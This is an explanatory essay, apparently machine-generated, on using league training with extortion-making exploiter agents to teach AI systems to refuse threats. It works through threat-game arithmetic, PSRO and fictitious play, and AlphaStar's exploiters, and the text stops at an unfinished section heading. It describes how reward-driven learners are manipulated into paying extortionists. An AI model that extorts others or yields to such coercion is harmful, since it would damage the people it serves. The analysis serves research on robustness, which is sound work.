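# League training with exploiter agents as a template for training AI systems to refuse threats

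## Threats, refusal and the pull of per-episode reward

League training is a form of reinforcement learning that trains an artificial agent against a growing population of other agents instead of a single opponent. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. The best-known example of league training is the league DeepMind built for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Such a league contains a main agent, which the developers want to use after training, and exploiters, which train only to find weaknesses in the main agent or in the league as a whole. The developers periodically save a copy of an agent, with its parameters frozen, and add it to the pool. The main agent therefore keeps facing old strategies along with new ones, and it needs a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation)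 that works against all of them.

A league could replace its exploiters with agents that extort. Each would demand a payment, harm anyone who refused, and learn which opponents are worth threatening. A main agent that always paid would attract demands, while one that always refused would deter them and should do better over many games. Nobody appears to have published a league of this kind, so whether the idea works is an open question. One difficulty is that the ordinary way of rewarding a learning agent pushes it towards paying, as a game with three outcomes shows.

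### The threat game

A threat here is one agent's announcement that it will do something that harms both itself and another agent unless the other agent pays. The threat-maker is the agent that decides whether to make the announcement. The agent that receives it, whose training is the subject here, is the target.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defined a threat as an assertion that one will do, depending on how the other party behaves, something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. That preference is an essential part of the definition. His example is a man who threatens to blow up himself and his companion over an open window. The companion will ignore him unless the man has taken the decision out of his own hands. A driver can do this by going too fast to stop. A threat-maker can also pass the decision to someone who would be glad to carry out the threat,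 or arrange to suffer a penalty if he backs down. A committed threat is one the threat-maker is certain to carry out if the target refuses.

In the threat game, the threat-maker either leaves the target alone or makes a committed threat. If a threat comes, the target pays or refuses.

| What happens | Threat-maker gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-maker leaves the target alone | 0 | 0 |
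| Threat-maker threatens, target pays | +2 | −2 |
| Threat-maker threatens, target refuses | −1 | −5 |

These payoffs are illustrative. The results that follow from them are this reference's own arithmetic, with no experiment behind them.

The first two rows each add up to zero and the third adds up to −6, so this is a general-sum game, in which both sides can lose or both can gain. StarCraft is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A threat in the sense used here cannot exist in a two-player zero-sum game, because any act that made the threat-maker lose a point would give the target a point. Applying league training to threats therefore means leaving the class of games AlphaStar's league was built for.

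The bottom row also shows why commitment matters. If the threat-maker can back down without penalty after a refusal, it gets 0 instead of −1, so its threat is empty. Following Schelling, we could make the threat credible in this game by attaching any penalty larger than 1 to backing down. He also argued, against a common view among game theorists of his day, that a threat need not hurt the target more than the threat-maker. A target that is sure the threat is real pays because −2 is better than −5, and it would still pay if carrying out the threat gave the threat-maker −50 instead of −1.

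It stops being the same once there is some chance of refusal. Let r be the refusal rate, the probability that the target refuses when it faces a threat. The threat-maker then expects

2(1 − r) − 1·r = 2 − 3r

from threatening, against 0 from leaving the target alone. Threatening pays only while r is below 2/3.

More generally, if the threat-maker gains g from a payment and loses c by carrying out the threat, the threshold is g/(g + c), regardless of how much the threat would harm the target. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work and how to make them less feasible, gives an example in which Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. Her threshold is 1,000/1,500, or 2/3 again. The essay then adds a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's, which Bob is certain to press if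 she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500, so the threshold falls to 2/7 and Bob can deter her while refusing much less often. But each refusal now costs him $11,000 instead of $10,000.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent or mixture of opponents, and an equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. Let q be the threat rate, the probability that an episode (one round of the game) brings a threat. If q is above zero, the target's best response is to never refuse. If the target never refuses, the threat-maker's best response is to always threaten. So constant threats with no refusals (q = 1, r = 0) is an equilibrium, in which the threat-maker collects 2 every episode.

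The other kind has q = 0 and r at 2/3 or higher. The threat-maker makes no threats because it would gain nothing from them, and the target loses nothing by keeping a high refusal rate because no threats arrive. The target's payoff is 2 higher than in the first kind. Nothing lies between the two kinds, because if any threats arrive, the target does better by giving in to all of them.

The second kind is fragile, though. It depends on a choice that the target never has to make, and if a committed threat did arrive, by accident or as an experiment, the target would do better in that round by giving in. The target's refusal policy is a standing rule, worth holding only because it affects whether threats are made at all. It can have that effect only if the threat-maker knows or predicts the policy, perhaps from a record of past answers.

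Perfect prediction would not determine which equilibrium the two sides reach. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can read and simulate each other's source code. The target might refuse, and the threat-maker, foreseeing this, might make no threat. It is just as plausible on its face that the threat-maker verifiably commits first and the target, foreseeing that, gives in. The essay finds no obvious solution, and the threat game also has none without some further fact about who commits first or who adapts to whom.

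### Warnings, offers and lawful penalties

An agent that refused every unwelcome conditional demand would be useless, and in some cases dangerous. An agent trained to refuse threats would therefore have to tell them from several things that resemble them.

Schelling distinguished warnings from threats. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, because you would want to call them anyway if he stayed, whereas telling him that you will shoot is a threat. If the threat-maker in the game gains 1 from the harmful act instead of losing 1, its statement becomes a warning. Issuing it then earns an expected 2(1 − r) + r = 2 − r, where r is the refusal rate, and this is positive for every r. Refusing warnings on principle therefore deters nobody, and the target receives −5 each time it refuses.

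Offers are harder to separate from threats because they share the same logical form. The entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both as proposals of the type "I will do this if and only if you do that", and distinguishes them by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline of how things would otherwise have gone. A robber makes a threat because a victim who keeps her valuables comes to harm, which is worse than normal. If a customer declines a holiday package, he gets no holiday, which is normal, so the salesman has made an offer.

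Whether a proposal is a threat depends on what counts as "normal". Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set the terms of the modern debate, imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide in every case, but then threatening to fire a worker who shirks would count as a coercive threat, since the worker would prefer to be paid for nothing. Alan Wertheimer asked instead whether the proposal would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often depends on his rights.

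A training population could easily reproduce the slave owner's case. If every episode opens with a demand for 2, the target's usual result is −2, and a threat-maker that demands only 1 looks generous. The threat game avoids this by stipulating a baseline in which the threat-maker leaves the target alone and both get 0.

The baseline also distinguishes announcing a refusal from making a threat. If a target announces "I will refuse if you threaten me" and the threat-maker heeds it, the threat-maker ends up with 0, which is what it had to begin with. By Schelling's definition, the announcement still closely resembles a threat, because the target promises to take −5 when it could have −2 in order to change what the other side does.

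The dispute is sharpest over lawful penalties. Suppose a state demands a fine of 2 and will otherwise prosecute, in which case the offender would lose 5 and the state 1. These payoffs are identical to those of the threat game. Kiener's *Coercion* describes two camps. On "moralised" views, a proposal coerces only if it is illegitimate, so an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces, and one who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not. On non-moralised views, the robber with a gun and the police officer who orders him to drop it are both coercing someone, and whether they should is a separate question. Blackmail is hard to judge by any simple test of legitimacy, because reporting a crime is legitimate and the wrong seems to lie in tying the report to an unrelated demand. Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* rejects the idea that a threat is wrong just because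 the threatened act is wrong. He argues that a credible bluff is likely to be a different and worse wrong than a deliberately false warning about harm from another source.

Two more practical tests can disagree. The first comes from the discussion beneath *Implicit extortion*, an essay about how reinforcement learners come to pay extortionists. Under this test, a demand is extortion if you are worse off when others expect you to pay, and trade if you are better off. Another participant was unconvinced, and asked how the test would classify a café that takes a little less care over the coffee of people who never tip. The second test, in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, is whether having the mechanism helps or harms the average agent. The two tests disagree about fines. An offender who was known never to give in might well escape fines if prosecuting him cost more than it was worth, so the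 first test classes a fine as extortion. The second does not, because the average citizen gains from having enforceable laws. The second test seems the better guide to what an AI system should refuse, but it requires a judgement about society at large, which can't be read from a payoff table.

### What the target learns

Per-episode reward credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. In the threat game a threat arrives with probability q. The target then pays with probability 1 − r and loses 2, or refuses with probability r and loses 5. Its expected reward is

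−q[2(1 − r) + 5r] = −q(2 + 3r).

With q fixed, the reward falls at a rate of 3q as the refusal rate r rises, because refusing a threat loses 5 and giving in loses 2. This holds at every refusal rate, as long as any threats arrive.

In episodes without a threat, a standard learner gets 0 and has no choice to make, so it learns nothing about refusing. In episodes with a threat, it gets −2 if it pays and −5 if it refuses, so each threat it meets in training makes it, on average, more likely to pay. Refusal is favoured because known payers get threats and known refusers do not, but no single episode contains that comparison.

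The threat-maker, by contrast, can learn whom to threaten by simple trial and error, because its payoff, which averages 2 − 3r, arrives in the same episode as the threat. Even an untrained target that refuses at random half the time yields an average of 0.5 per threat.

Adaptive threat-makers do not solve this problem on their own. Suppose the threat-maker always plays its best response to the current r. The target's reward is then −2 when it never refuses, −3.5 when it refuses half the time and nearly −4 just below the threshold of 2/3, where it jumps to 0. A learner that starts out paying and takes small steps therefore gets less reward the more it refuses, until it reaches the threshold and refusal becomes the best policy. Beyond the threshold, q is zero and the reward no longer changes with r, so the target's refusal rate can drift. If it drifts below 2/3, the threats return.

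*Implicit extortion* makes the same diagnosis for reinforcement learning in general, and shows that the manipulator doesn't need to announce a threat. It can simply do damage whenever the target fails to pay, and the target learns to pay. In the essay's example, the manipulator asks for $100 at a time and must spend $500 to cause $150 of trouble. But a trained target refuses only when it is exploring, say one time in ten. Over ten demands, the manipulator collects $900, spends $500 once and keeps $400. By the formula above, the threshold is 100/600, or one refusal in six. Learning a model of the world and planning with it would not help, since the model would correctly predict that refusing brings trouble.

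The essay concedes that paying a committed extortionist usually has the best consequences once he has turned up; the mistake is having a policy of paying. If manipulators pick their victims by past behaviour, each payment leads to more demands. Those demands arrive over a longer span than the one over which the learner adjusts its policy, so the learner never connects them to the payment. One commenter asked who would be doing the extorting if reinforcement learners are so short-sighted. The reply listed humans, systems trained to imitate humans, and reinforcement learners whose reward happens to encourage extortion. Threat-making exploiters would belong to the last group by design.

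Such a learner also cannot detect the distinctions drawn in the previous section. The manipulator in the essay can begin with an offer, sending back $20 for every $10 it receives, then shrink the reward and phase in the punishment once paying has become a habit. The learner responds to the difference between paying and not paying, which can be the same whether it comes from a reward or a punishment. *Mechanism design for AI* concludes that if a planner can use rewards and penalties to steer a learning agent into cooperating, the agent can just as easily be made to pay protection money every day.

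One possible fix is to change the reward. According to the discussion of *Implicit extortion*, a reinforcement learner could acquire something like human vindictiveness if its reward function favoured it. In the threat game, a bonus of more than 3 for each refusal would push the target towards refusing. But the designer would have to decide in advance whether refusing each kind of demand deserves the bonus, including the fine and the robbery. The bonus would also replace the threat-makers' intended role in training, since the target would learn to refuse whether or not refusing ever deterred a threat-maker.

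## Fictitious play and policy-space response oracles on a threat game

League training belongs to a family of methods that search for an equilibrium by repeatedly computing best responses to what the opponents have done so far. The early methods are simple enough to run by hand on the threat game. They usually end with the target paying, and adding more threat-makers does not change that. The result can change if some threat-makers choose targets based on how those targets responded to earlier threats.

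### Fictitious play

George Brown published fictitious play in 1951 as a method for calculating the value of a game. Each player keeps a tally of the other's past choices and uses it as a forecast. If the opponent has gone left in seven rounds out of ten, the player assumes a 70% chance of left next time. The player picks the best response to that forecast, and both tallies grow by one. Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that the tallied frequencies approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Robinson described the players as choosing in turn, but in modern versions they usually update at the same time. Berger showed in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that taking turns, as in Brown's original version, allows a simple proof of convergence for a large class of games in which a single ranking of outcomes captures every player's reasons to switch.

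Fictitious play has no such guarantee in general-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game in which each player has three options, arranged in a ring. Player A scores 1 by choosing the same option as B, and B scores 1 by choosing the option one step further round than A's. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option with probability 1/3. Under fictitious play, B moves a step ahead, A eventually catches up, and B moves ahead again. Each run of repeated choices lasts longer than the one before, because a longer tally of past choices takes longer to outweigh, so the frequencies never settle. *On the convergence of fictitious play* (1998) shows that fictitious play generally cannot converge cyclically to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two options.

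Each side in the threat game has two options. Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, proved that a continuous-time version of fictitious play approaches equilibrium in games of that size, provided they are nondegenerate, which rules out certain ties. The threat game has such a tie, since paying and refusing are equally good for a target that nobody threatens, so the proof does not cover it.

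Suppose the threat-maker's tally starts with ten refusals and the target's starts with one threat. The threat-maker forecasts a refusal rate of 1, so it doesn't threaten. The target forecasts a threat rate above zero, so its best response is to plan to pay. After six rounds of such plans, the threat-maker's forecast is 10/16, which is below the threshold of 2/3. From then on it threatens every time and the target pays every time. More rounds without a threat would not have brought refusal back, because even after a million of them, the one threat in the target's tally would still make paying better by about three millionths of a point.

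If the target's tally contains no threats, whether threats ever begin depends on how the target breaks ties. A target that breaks ties in favour of refusing is never threatened. If it tosses a coin instead, its tallied refusal rate moves towards one half, and threats begin once the rate falls below 2/3.

Fictitious play also assumes that the threat-maker can see how the target planned to respond to a threat, even in rounds where none was made. If the threat-maker can only count actual responses, its record stays at ten refusals and it never learns that the target has become willing to pay.

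### From double oracle to PSRO

Fictitious play needs a list of every strategy, and most games of interest have too many to list. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, trace the usual remedy to the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003. The algorithm starts with a few strategies for each player and finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies. It then finds each player's best response to that equilibrium in the full game, adds these responses to the lists, and repeats. When neither player can improve on the current equilibrium, it is also an equilibrium of the full game. Sometimes the lists must grow to include every strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, whose only equilibrium uses all three moves.

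Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to policies that neural networks learn. They had noticed that agents trained side by side overfit to each other and cope badly with unfamiliar opponents. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a population of policies for each player, usually starting with a single policy that acts at random. It then repeats four steps:

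1. Play the stored policies against each other and enter each player's average payoff in a table.
2. Run a solver on the table to give every stored policy a weight.
3. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning, against opponents drawn according to those weights. The opponents are frozen copies.
4. Add the new policies to the populations, unless they bring no improvement, in which case stop.

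Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that weight the opponent's past policies differently. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. If all the weight goes to the newest policy, each player responds only to the other's latest policy. Bighashdel and colleagues count AlphaStar's league, which gives more weight to opponents the agent finds difficult, among the algorithms PSRO inspired.

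*Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2021) describes PSRO as ending when every best response is already in the population. In practice, according to Bighashdel and colleagues, developers stop after a set number of rounds or when the estimated regret, the amount a player could gain by switching to its best response, is small enough. This estimate can be too low because reinforcement learning may fail to find the best response.

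On the threat game, PSRO begins with a threat-maker that threatens half the time and a target that refuses half the time. Threatening this target is profitable, so the first trained threat-maker always threatens. The first trained target always pays. The payoff table now looks like this, with the threat-maker's average first:

| | Target refuses half the time | Target always pays |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-maker threatens half the time | +0.25, −1.75 | +1, −1 |
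| Threat-maker always threatens | +0.5, −3.5 | +2, −2 |

Always threatening is better for the threat-maker in both columns, and always paying is better for the target in both rows, so an equilibrium solver puts all the weight on these two policies. They are also best responses to each other in the full game. The next round of training therefore finds no improvement, and PSRO stops without ever having trained a target that refuses.

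### Why more threat-makers do not help

A policy is weakly dominated if another policy does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. In the threat game, paying weakly dominates refusing, because refusing loses 3 more than paying when the opponent makes a threat, and the two do equally well otherwise.

The same holds for a whole population of threat-makers. Say that threat-maker i has weight wᵢ, threatens with probability qᵢ, demands dᵢ and does harm hᵢ to a target that refuses. Always refusing then costs the target

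Σ wᵢqᵢ(hᵢ − dᵢ)

more than always paying. No term is negative as long as each threat-maker would do more harm than it demands, so a larger population can only add to the cost. The best refusal can hope for is a tie, when nobody threatens.

The trouble comes from freezing the opponents. This turns step 3 into an ordinary single-agent learning problem, so PSRO can use standard reinforcement learning. But frozen threat-makers keep making threats at the same rate whatever the target does, so refusing cannot deter them. They can adapt in the next round of training, but by then the target's best-response step has already produced another policy that pays.

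Letting the opponents shift during training is not enough by itself to teach a policy to refuse threats. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for zero-sum games that changes the weights on the stored opponents while the new policy is still learning. On the threat game, each update would still favour paying.

If the populations start with a target that always refuses and a threat-maker that does not threaten it, neither can gain by changing, so double oracle stops there. Double oracle can therefore preserve deterrence that someone has put in by hand, even though it would not have found it.

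Exploration removes that tie. To stop new policies from overfitting to a single equilibrium, the solvers that Lanctot and colleagues tested give each of the K + 1 policies in a population a probability of at least γ/(K + 1), where γ sets the amount of exploration. With γ at 0.1 and two stored threat-makers, one of which always threatens, at least 5% of episodes include a threat. A refuser then loses at least 0.15 per episode compared with a payer, so the best-response step strictly favors replacing it.

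### What the guarantees are worth

In two-player zero-sum games, PSRO converges to an equilibrium with any of three standard solvers: equal weights, exact equilibrium weights, and the approximate solver that Lanctot and colleagues introduced. It does not matter which equilibrium PSRO finds, because in these games a player who follows any equilibrium is guaranteed at least the game's value whatever the opponent does.

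Part of this also holds in general-sum games. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with an equilibrium solver converges in any finite game, provided training always has some chance of finding an improvement where one exists. The target paying is an equilibrium of the threat game, so PSRO can end there while working correctly. Parallel versions can lose this guarantee. *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) reports that a parallel scheme from the original PSRO work failed to converge in small random games even with exact best responses.

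The more serious loss is that equilibria stop being interchangeable, as *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) points out. One player can follow one equilibrium while the other follows a different one. In the threat game, a threat-maker from the equilibrium with constant threats could meet a target from the equilibrium with deterrence. They would get −1 and −5, the worst outcome for both.

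Marris and colleagues proposed aiming for correlated equilibria instead. A trusted device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player what to do. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. Their example is two drivers at a junction who can each go or wait. In the equilibrium where they randomise independently, each goes with probability 1/11, so both wait in 100 cases out of 121 and they crash in one. A traffic light that picks one driver at random to go avoids both outcomes.

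Joint PSRO, an algorithm by Marris and colleagues, gives weights to combinations of policies. Its correlated-equilibrium version trains a best response to each recommendation a player might receive, and stops when no such response increases that player's payoff. They proved that this version converges to a correlated equilibrium in general-sum games with any number of players. In tests with exact best responses, a variant of the algorithm reached the highest attainable total payoff in Sheriff, a negotiation game in which a smuggler can bribe the sheriff.

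In a correlated equilibrium of the threat game, the device can never recommend a threat and a refusal together, because the target would do better to pay. It can recommend any mixture of successful threats and peace, as long as it recommends refusal in at least two thirds of the peaceful cases. The two players' payoffs add up to zero in all these mixtures, so choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff doesn't determine whether the target gets threatened.

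Marris and colleagues recommend the correlated equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly, as measured by Gini impurity. In the threat game, the target is then threatened and pays in 5/14 of episodes and is left alone in the rest, for an average payoff of about −0.71. That is better for the target than −2, but it requires a refuser to be in the population already. Joint PSRO gives no more incentive to add one than ordinary PSRO does, because whatever the device recommends, the target faces some fixed chance of a threat, and paying is at least as good as refusing.

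### Threat-makers that choose their victims

So far the threat-makers have ignored how the target answered earlier threats. Suppose instead that the same two agents play the threat game five times in one episode, and that the threat-maker has a record of the target's answers. An indiscriminate threat-maker threatens in every round. A selective one threatens in the first round and then threatens again only if the target has never refused. Their totals over the five rounds, again with the threat-maker's first, are:

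| | Target always pays | Target always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-maker leaves the target alone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Indiscriminate threat-maker | +10, −10 | −5, −25 |
| Selective threat-maker | +10, −10 | −1, −5 |

Against the selective threat-maker, a refuser loses 5 once and a payer loses 2 five times. Refusing the first threat is now strictly better than paying, as it would be in any episode of three or more rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning can learn this because the benefit of refusing comes in the same episode as the loss.

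The makeup of the threat-maker population therefore matters in a way its size did not. Let s be the share of threat-makers that are selective, with the rest indiscriminate. A target that always pays gets −10 whatever s is, while one that always refuses gets −25 + 20s. Always refusing does better only if more than three quarters of the threat-makers are selective.

PSRO probably would not produce selective threat-makers on its own. Against a population of payers, selective and indiscriminate threats both earn 10. Against a target that answers at random, past refusals don't help predict the next answer, and indiscriminate threats earn more. Selective threats earn strictly more than indiscriminate ones once the population contains an agent that always refuses, because the threat-maker loses 1 to that agent instead of 5. They also earn more than making no threats if more than one target in eleven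 pays.

This leaves a circular dependency between refusers and selective threat-makers. Developers could break it by adding an always-refusing policy to the target's starting population. The exploration floor in Lanctot and colleagues' solvers would then keep that policy among the opponents that new threat-makers train against.

Training still never tests how the target would answer a second threat, because the selective threat-maker gives up after one refusal. Against this threat-maker, a target that refuses once and then pays gets the same −5 as one that always refuses. It does better if the population contains any indiscriminate threat-makers, since it loses 13 to each of them instead of 25. But a threat-maker that persists against this target loses 1 in the first round and gains 8 over the next four. Training would need some selective threat-makers that test a refuser again before giving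 up on it. The refuser loses another 5 in each test, so the episodes would have to be longer for refusing to remain worthwhile.

### Recent work on exploration and general-sum games

Much of the newest PSRO research tries to reduce exploitability, which measures how much players could gain by changing strategy while the others' strategies stay fixed. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is close to the everyday meaning of the word, because anything the opponent gains comes at the agent's expense. In the threat game, exploitability can be zero even when the target is exploited in the everyday sense. If the threat-maker always threatens and the target always pays, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but the target loses 2 every episode.

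Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, proved that if a solver uses only the payoffs between stored policies, there are games in which PSRO either fails to converge or has to add every strategy first. Their alternative trains several candidate policies against different mixtures of opponents and keeps the one that gives the enlarged population the lowest achievable exploitability. They restricted the method to zero-sum games. A threat-game population with one policy that always threatens and one that pays is already perfect by this criterion, so adding a refuser could not improve it.

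In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model rewrites the solver, prompted mainly to make it converge faster to strategies with low exploitability. The solver may use one set of weights for training and another for evaluation. In a threat game, a designer could use this to train against mostly selective threat-makers and evaluate against a different mixture, but would also have to replace the measure of success.

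Methods that train on less data affect refusal more directly. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) mixes a small amount of exploration, δ, into the behaviour that policies train against, so every action has some chance of appearing in the data. The result is still an equilibrium up to an error of ε + 2Rδ, where ε is the error in the best responses and R is a constant on the scale of the payoffs. In the one-round threat game, this has the same drawback as the exploration floor, because a few threats always arrive and refusing them gives a lower payoff than paying.

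*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the simulator with a model of the game learned from a fixed dataset. Such a model could represent deterrence only if the data contained targets that refused and then received fewer threats. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) addresses the computation needed to fill the payoff table, which it identifies as the main bottleneck. This would reduce the computation a large league needs, but it would not add an incentive to train refusers.

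Two papers from 2025 apply PSRO to bargaining. One of them, *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, uses it for negotiations between language models that represent different cultures. The two sides add guidelines until neither has a new one to offer. The aim is consensus, and no threats are involved.

*Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) studies a general-sum game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a set of items. Each has a private outside offer to fall back on, and either can walk away. The paper's solver can look for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan is a best response to the other's in every self-contained part of the game, including parts that play never reaches. This requirement rules out threats that a player would not want to carry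 out.

Training against these equilibria reduced regret faster than training against ordinary ones. At the two settings that worked best, three of the comparisons were statistically significant, with p-values between 0.006 and 0.021. Konicki and colleagues suggest that equilibria containing empty threats may be especially easy to exploit in the full game, though they say the reasons need further study.

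On the one-round threat game, this solver would work against refusal. The threat-maker has committed itself, so its threat is credible, but the target's plan to refuse is not, because once a threat has arrived the target would do better to pay. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the threat-maker always threatens and the target always pays, so the solver would give refusing no weight even if a refuser were already in the population. The stopping rule could protect a refuser by accident. Konicki and colleagues ended a run when best responses brought an improvement of no more than 0.1, and switching from refusing to paying gains less than that if threats arrive in fewer than one episode in thirty.

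Another option is to change the objective of the best-response step. Bighashdel and colleagues describe experiments in which the choice of objective steered PSRO towards higher total payoffs for all players. In the threat game, rewarding the total payoff would discourage refusal, since the total is zero when the target pays and −6 when it refuses.

A reward for variety is more promising. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives new policies one bonus for behaving differently from stored policies and another for earning different payoffs against the stored opponents. The payoff bonus is the squared distance between the new policy's list of payoffs and the nearest mixture of existing lists. If the stored opponents are one threat-maker that leaves the target alone and one that always threatens, a payer's list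 is (0, −2) and a refuser's is (0, −5). If the target population contains only the payer, the refuser's list is a distance of 3 from the payer's, so the refuser's payoff bonus is 9 times the weight the developers give to payoff diversity.

When every episode includes a threat, refusing scores 3 less than paying, so a bonus weight above 1/3 is enough to make the best-response step produce a refuser. The bonus would also reward other unusual policies, and the solver could still give the refuser no weight in later training. But if an exploration floor kept the refuser in training, new threat-makers in the repeated game would have a reason to become selective.

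## AlphaStar's league and its exploiter agents

Fictitious play and PSRO train new policies against the strategies that earlier rounds produced. AlphaStar's league added exploiters, which made its StarCraft II agent stronger and harder to beat. A league of threat-makers would copy this part of the design. In the threat game, however, the way AlphaStar's league rewards exploiters and chooses opponents would train the target to give in to threats.

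In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. The game's strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its current self can go round such a cycle indefinitely, because it forgets how to beat old strategies as it learns to beat new ones. DeepMind found that training against a mixture of all the agent's past versions, as in fictitious play, still didn't produce strong agents. The company's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares DeepMind's solution to the way people practise. A player who wants to improve may ask a friend to play a particular strategy against them. The friend helps by exposing the player's flaws, and doesn't need to become good against everybody.

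### Three kinds of agent

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league of twelve learning agents. StarCraft players choose one of three "races", each with its own units, and the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. All twelve started as copies of networks trained to imitate human players in 971,000 recorded games. They then trained for 44 days, during which the league saved almost 900 frozen copies of them.

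Every agent received the same reward for a match: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The three kinds of agent differed in whom they played, when the league saved a copy of them, and whether they were then reset to their starting parameters.

| | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% forgotten players and past main exploiters | At regular intervals | Never |
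| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or older copies of them if it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | After every save |
| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | 25% chance after each save |

"Forgotten" players are past main agents that the current one can no longer beat. If there are no forgotten players or strong past exploiters, the 15% goes to games against current main agents.

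A newly reset main exploiter may lose nearly every game against a main agent that has trained for weeks, and so learn little. If its chance of winning is below 20%, it therefore plays half its games against older copies of the main agents.

The resets make exploiters more varied. An exploiter that kept training from its last success would tend to refine the same trick, while one reset to the imitation network has to find a way to win again. A main exploiter does not need to be a good player in general. If it beats the main agent with a reckless early attack, it has exposed a weakness, even if most other players could stop that attack.

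### How the league chooses opponents

Uniform sampling wastes many games on players the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar's alternative is prioritized fictitious self-play. If x is the probability that the learning agent A beats a frozen player B, the league picks B with probability

f(x) / Σ f(x′),

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents and x′ is A's chance of beating each one. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. An opponent that A always beats gets a weight of zero.

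The other weighting, f(x) = x(1 − x), is largest at x = 1/2, so it favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. Vinyals and colleagues used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling, since a much stronger opponent teaches little if the agent never wins. With three frozen players and p = 2, the two rules divide the games as follows:

| Chance of beating the frozen player | Uniform | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
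|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

Vinyals and colleagues describe the default weighting as a smooth approximation of max-min optimisation, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case result against any opponent. Uniform sampling maximises the average result. An exploiter's strategy may be strong but rare among hundreds of saved players, so an agent trained for its average result could ignore it. The default weighting makes the agent learn to counter it.

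### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues measured what each part contributed by running smaller leagues on one map with one race. The main agent reached an Elo rating of 1,540 in a league of main agents alone, 1,693 with main exploiters added, and 1,824 with league exploiters added as well. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Under the paper's formula, the total gain of 284 points means that the last agent would beat the first in about three games in four.

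The AlphaStar paper compared three whole leagues by relative population performance, which is the expected win rate between two leagues when each plays its best mixture of agents. A league therefore scores badly if the other can exploit it. Scores ranged from 6% to 62%.

Another set of trials measured forgetting as an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. This average was 46% for pure self-play and between 69% and 71% for the three methods that also used past versions. Pure self-play still achieved a high Elo rating, so a strong agent can have forgotten how to beat some of its old opponents.

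In the full league, the agents playing Protoss, one of StarCraft II's three races, formed about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Main agents formed so few cycles among themselves because newer ones consistently beat older ones.

The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on Battle.net, the game's official online service. This test was designed to exclude repeated exploitation. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and the team used several in the final round, partly to avoid identification. An earlier round ended early because players had worked out who they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues say the results "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player quoted in the announcement, said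 he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

This omission is serious for threats, because opponents who meet an anonymous agent only once cannot learn whether it refuses threats. The Battle.net result is therefore evidence that the agent is strong against a broad population, but it doesn't show how the agent would do against someone who had studied it.

### Better exploiters

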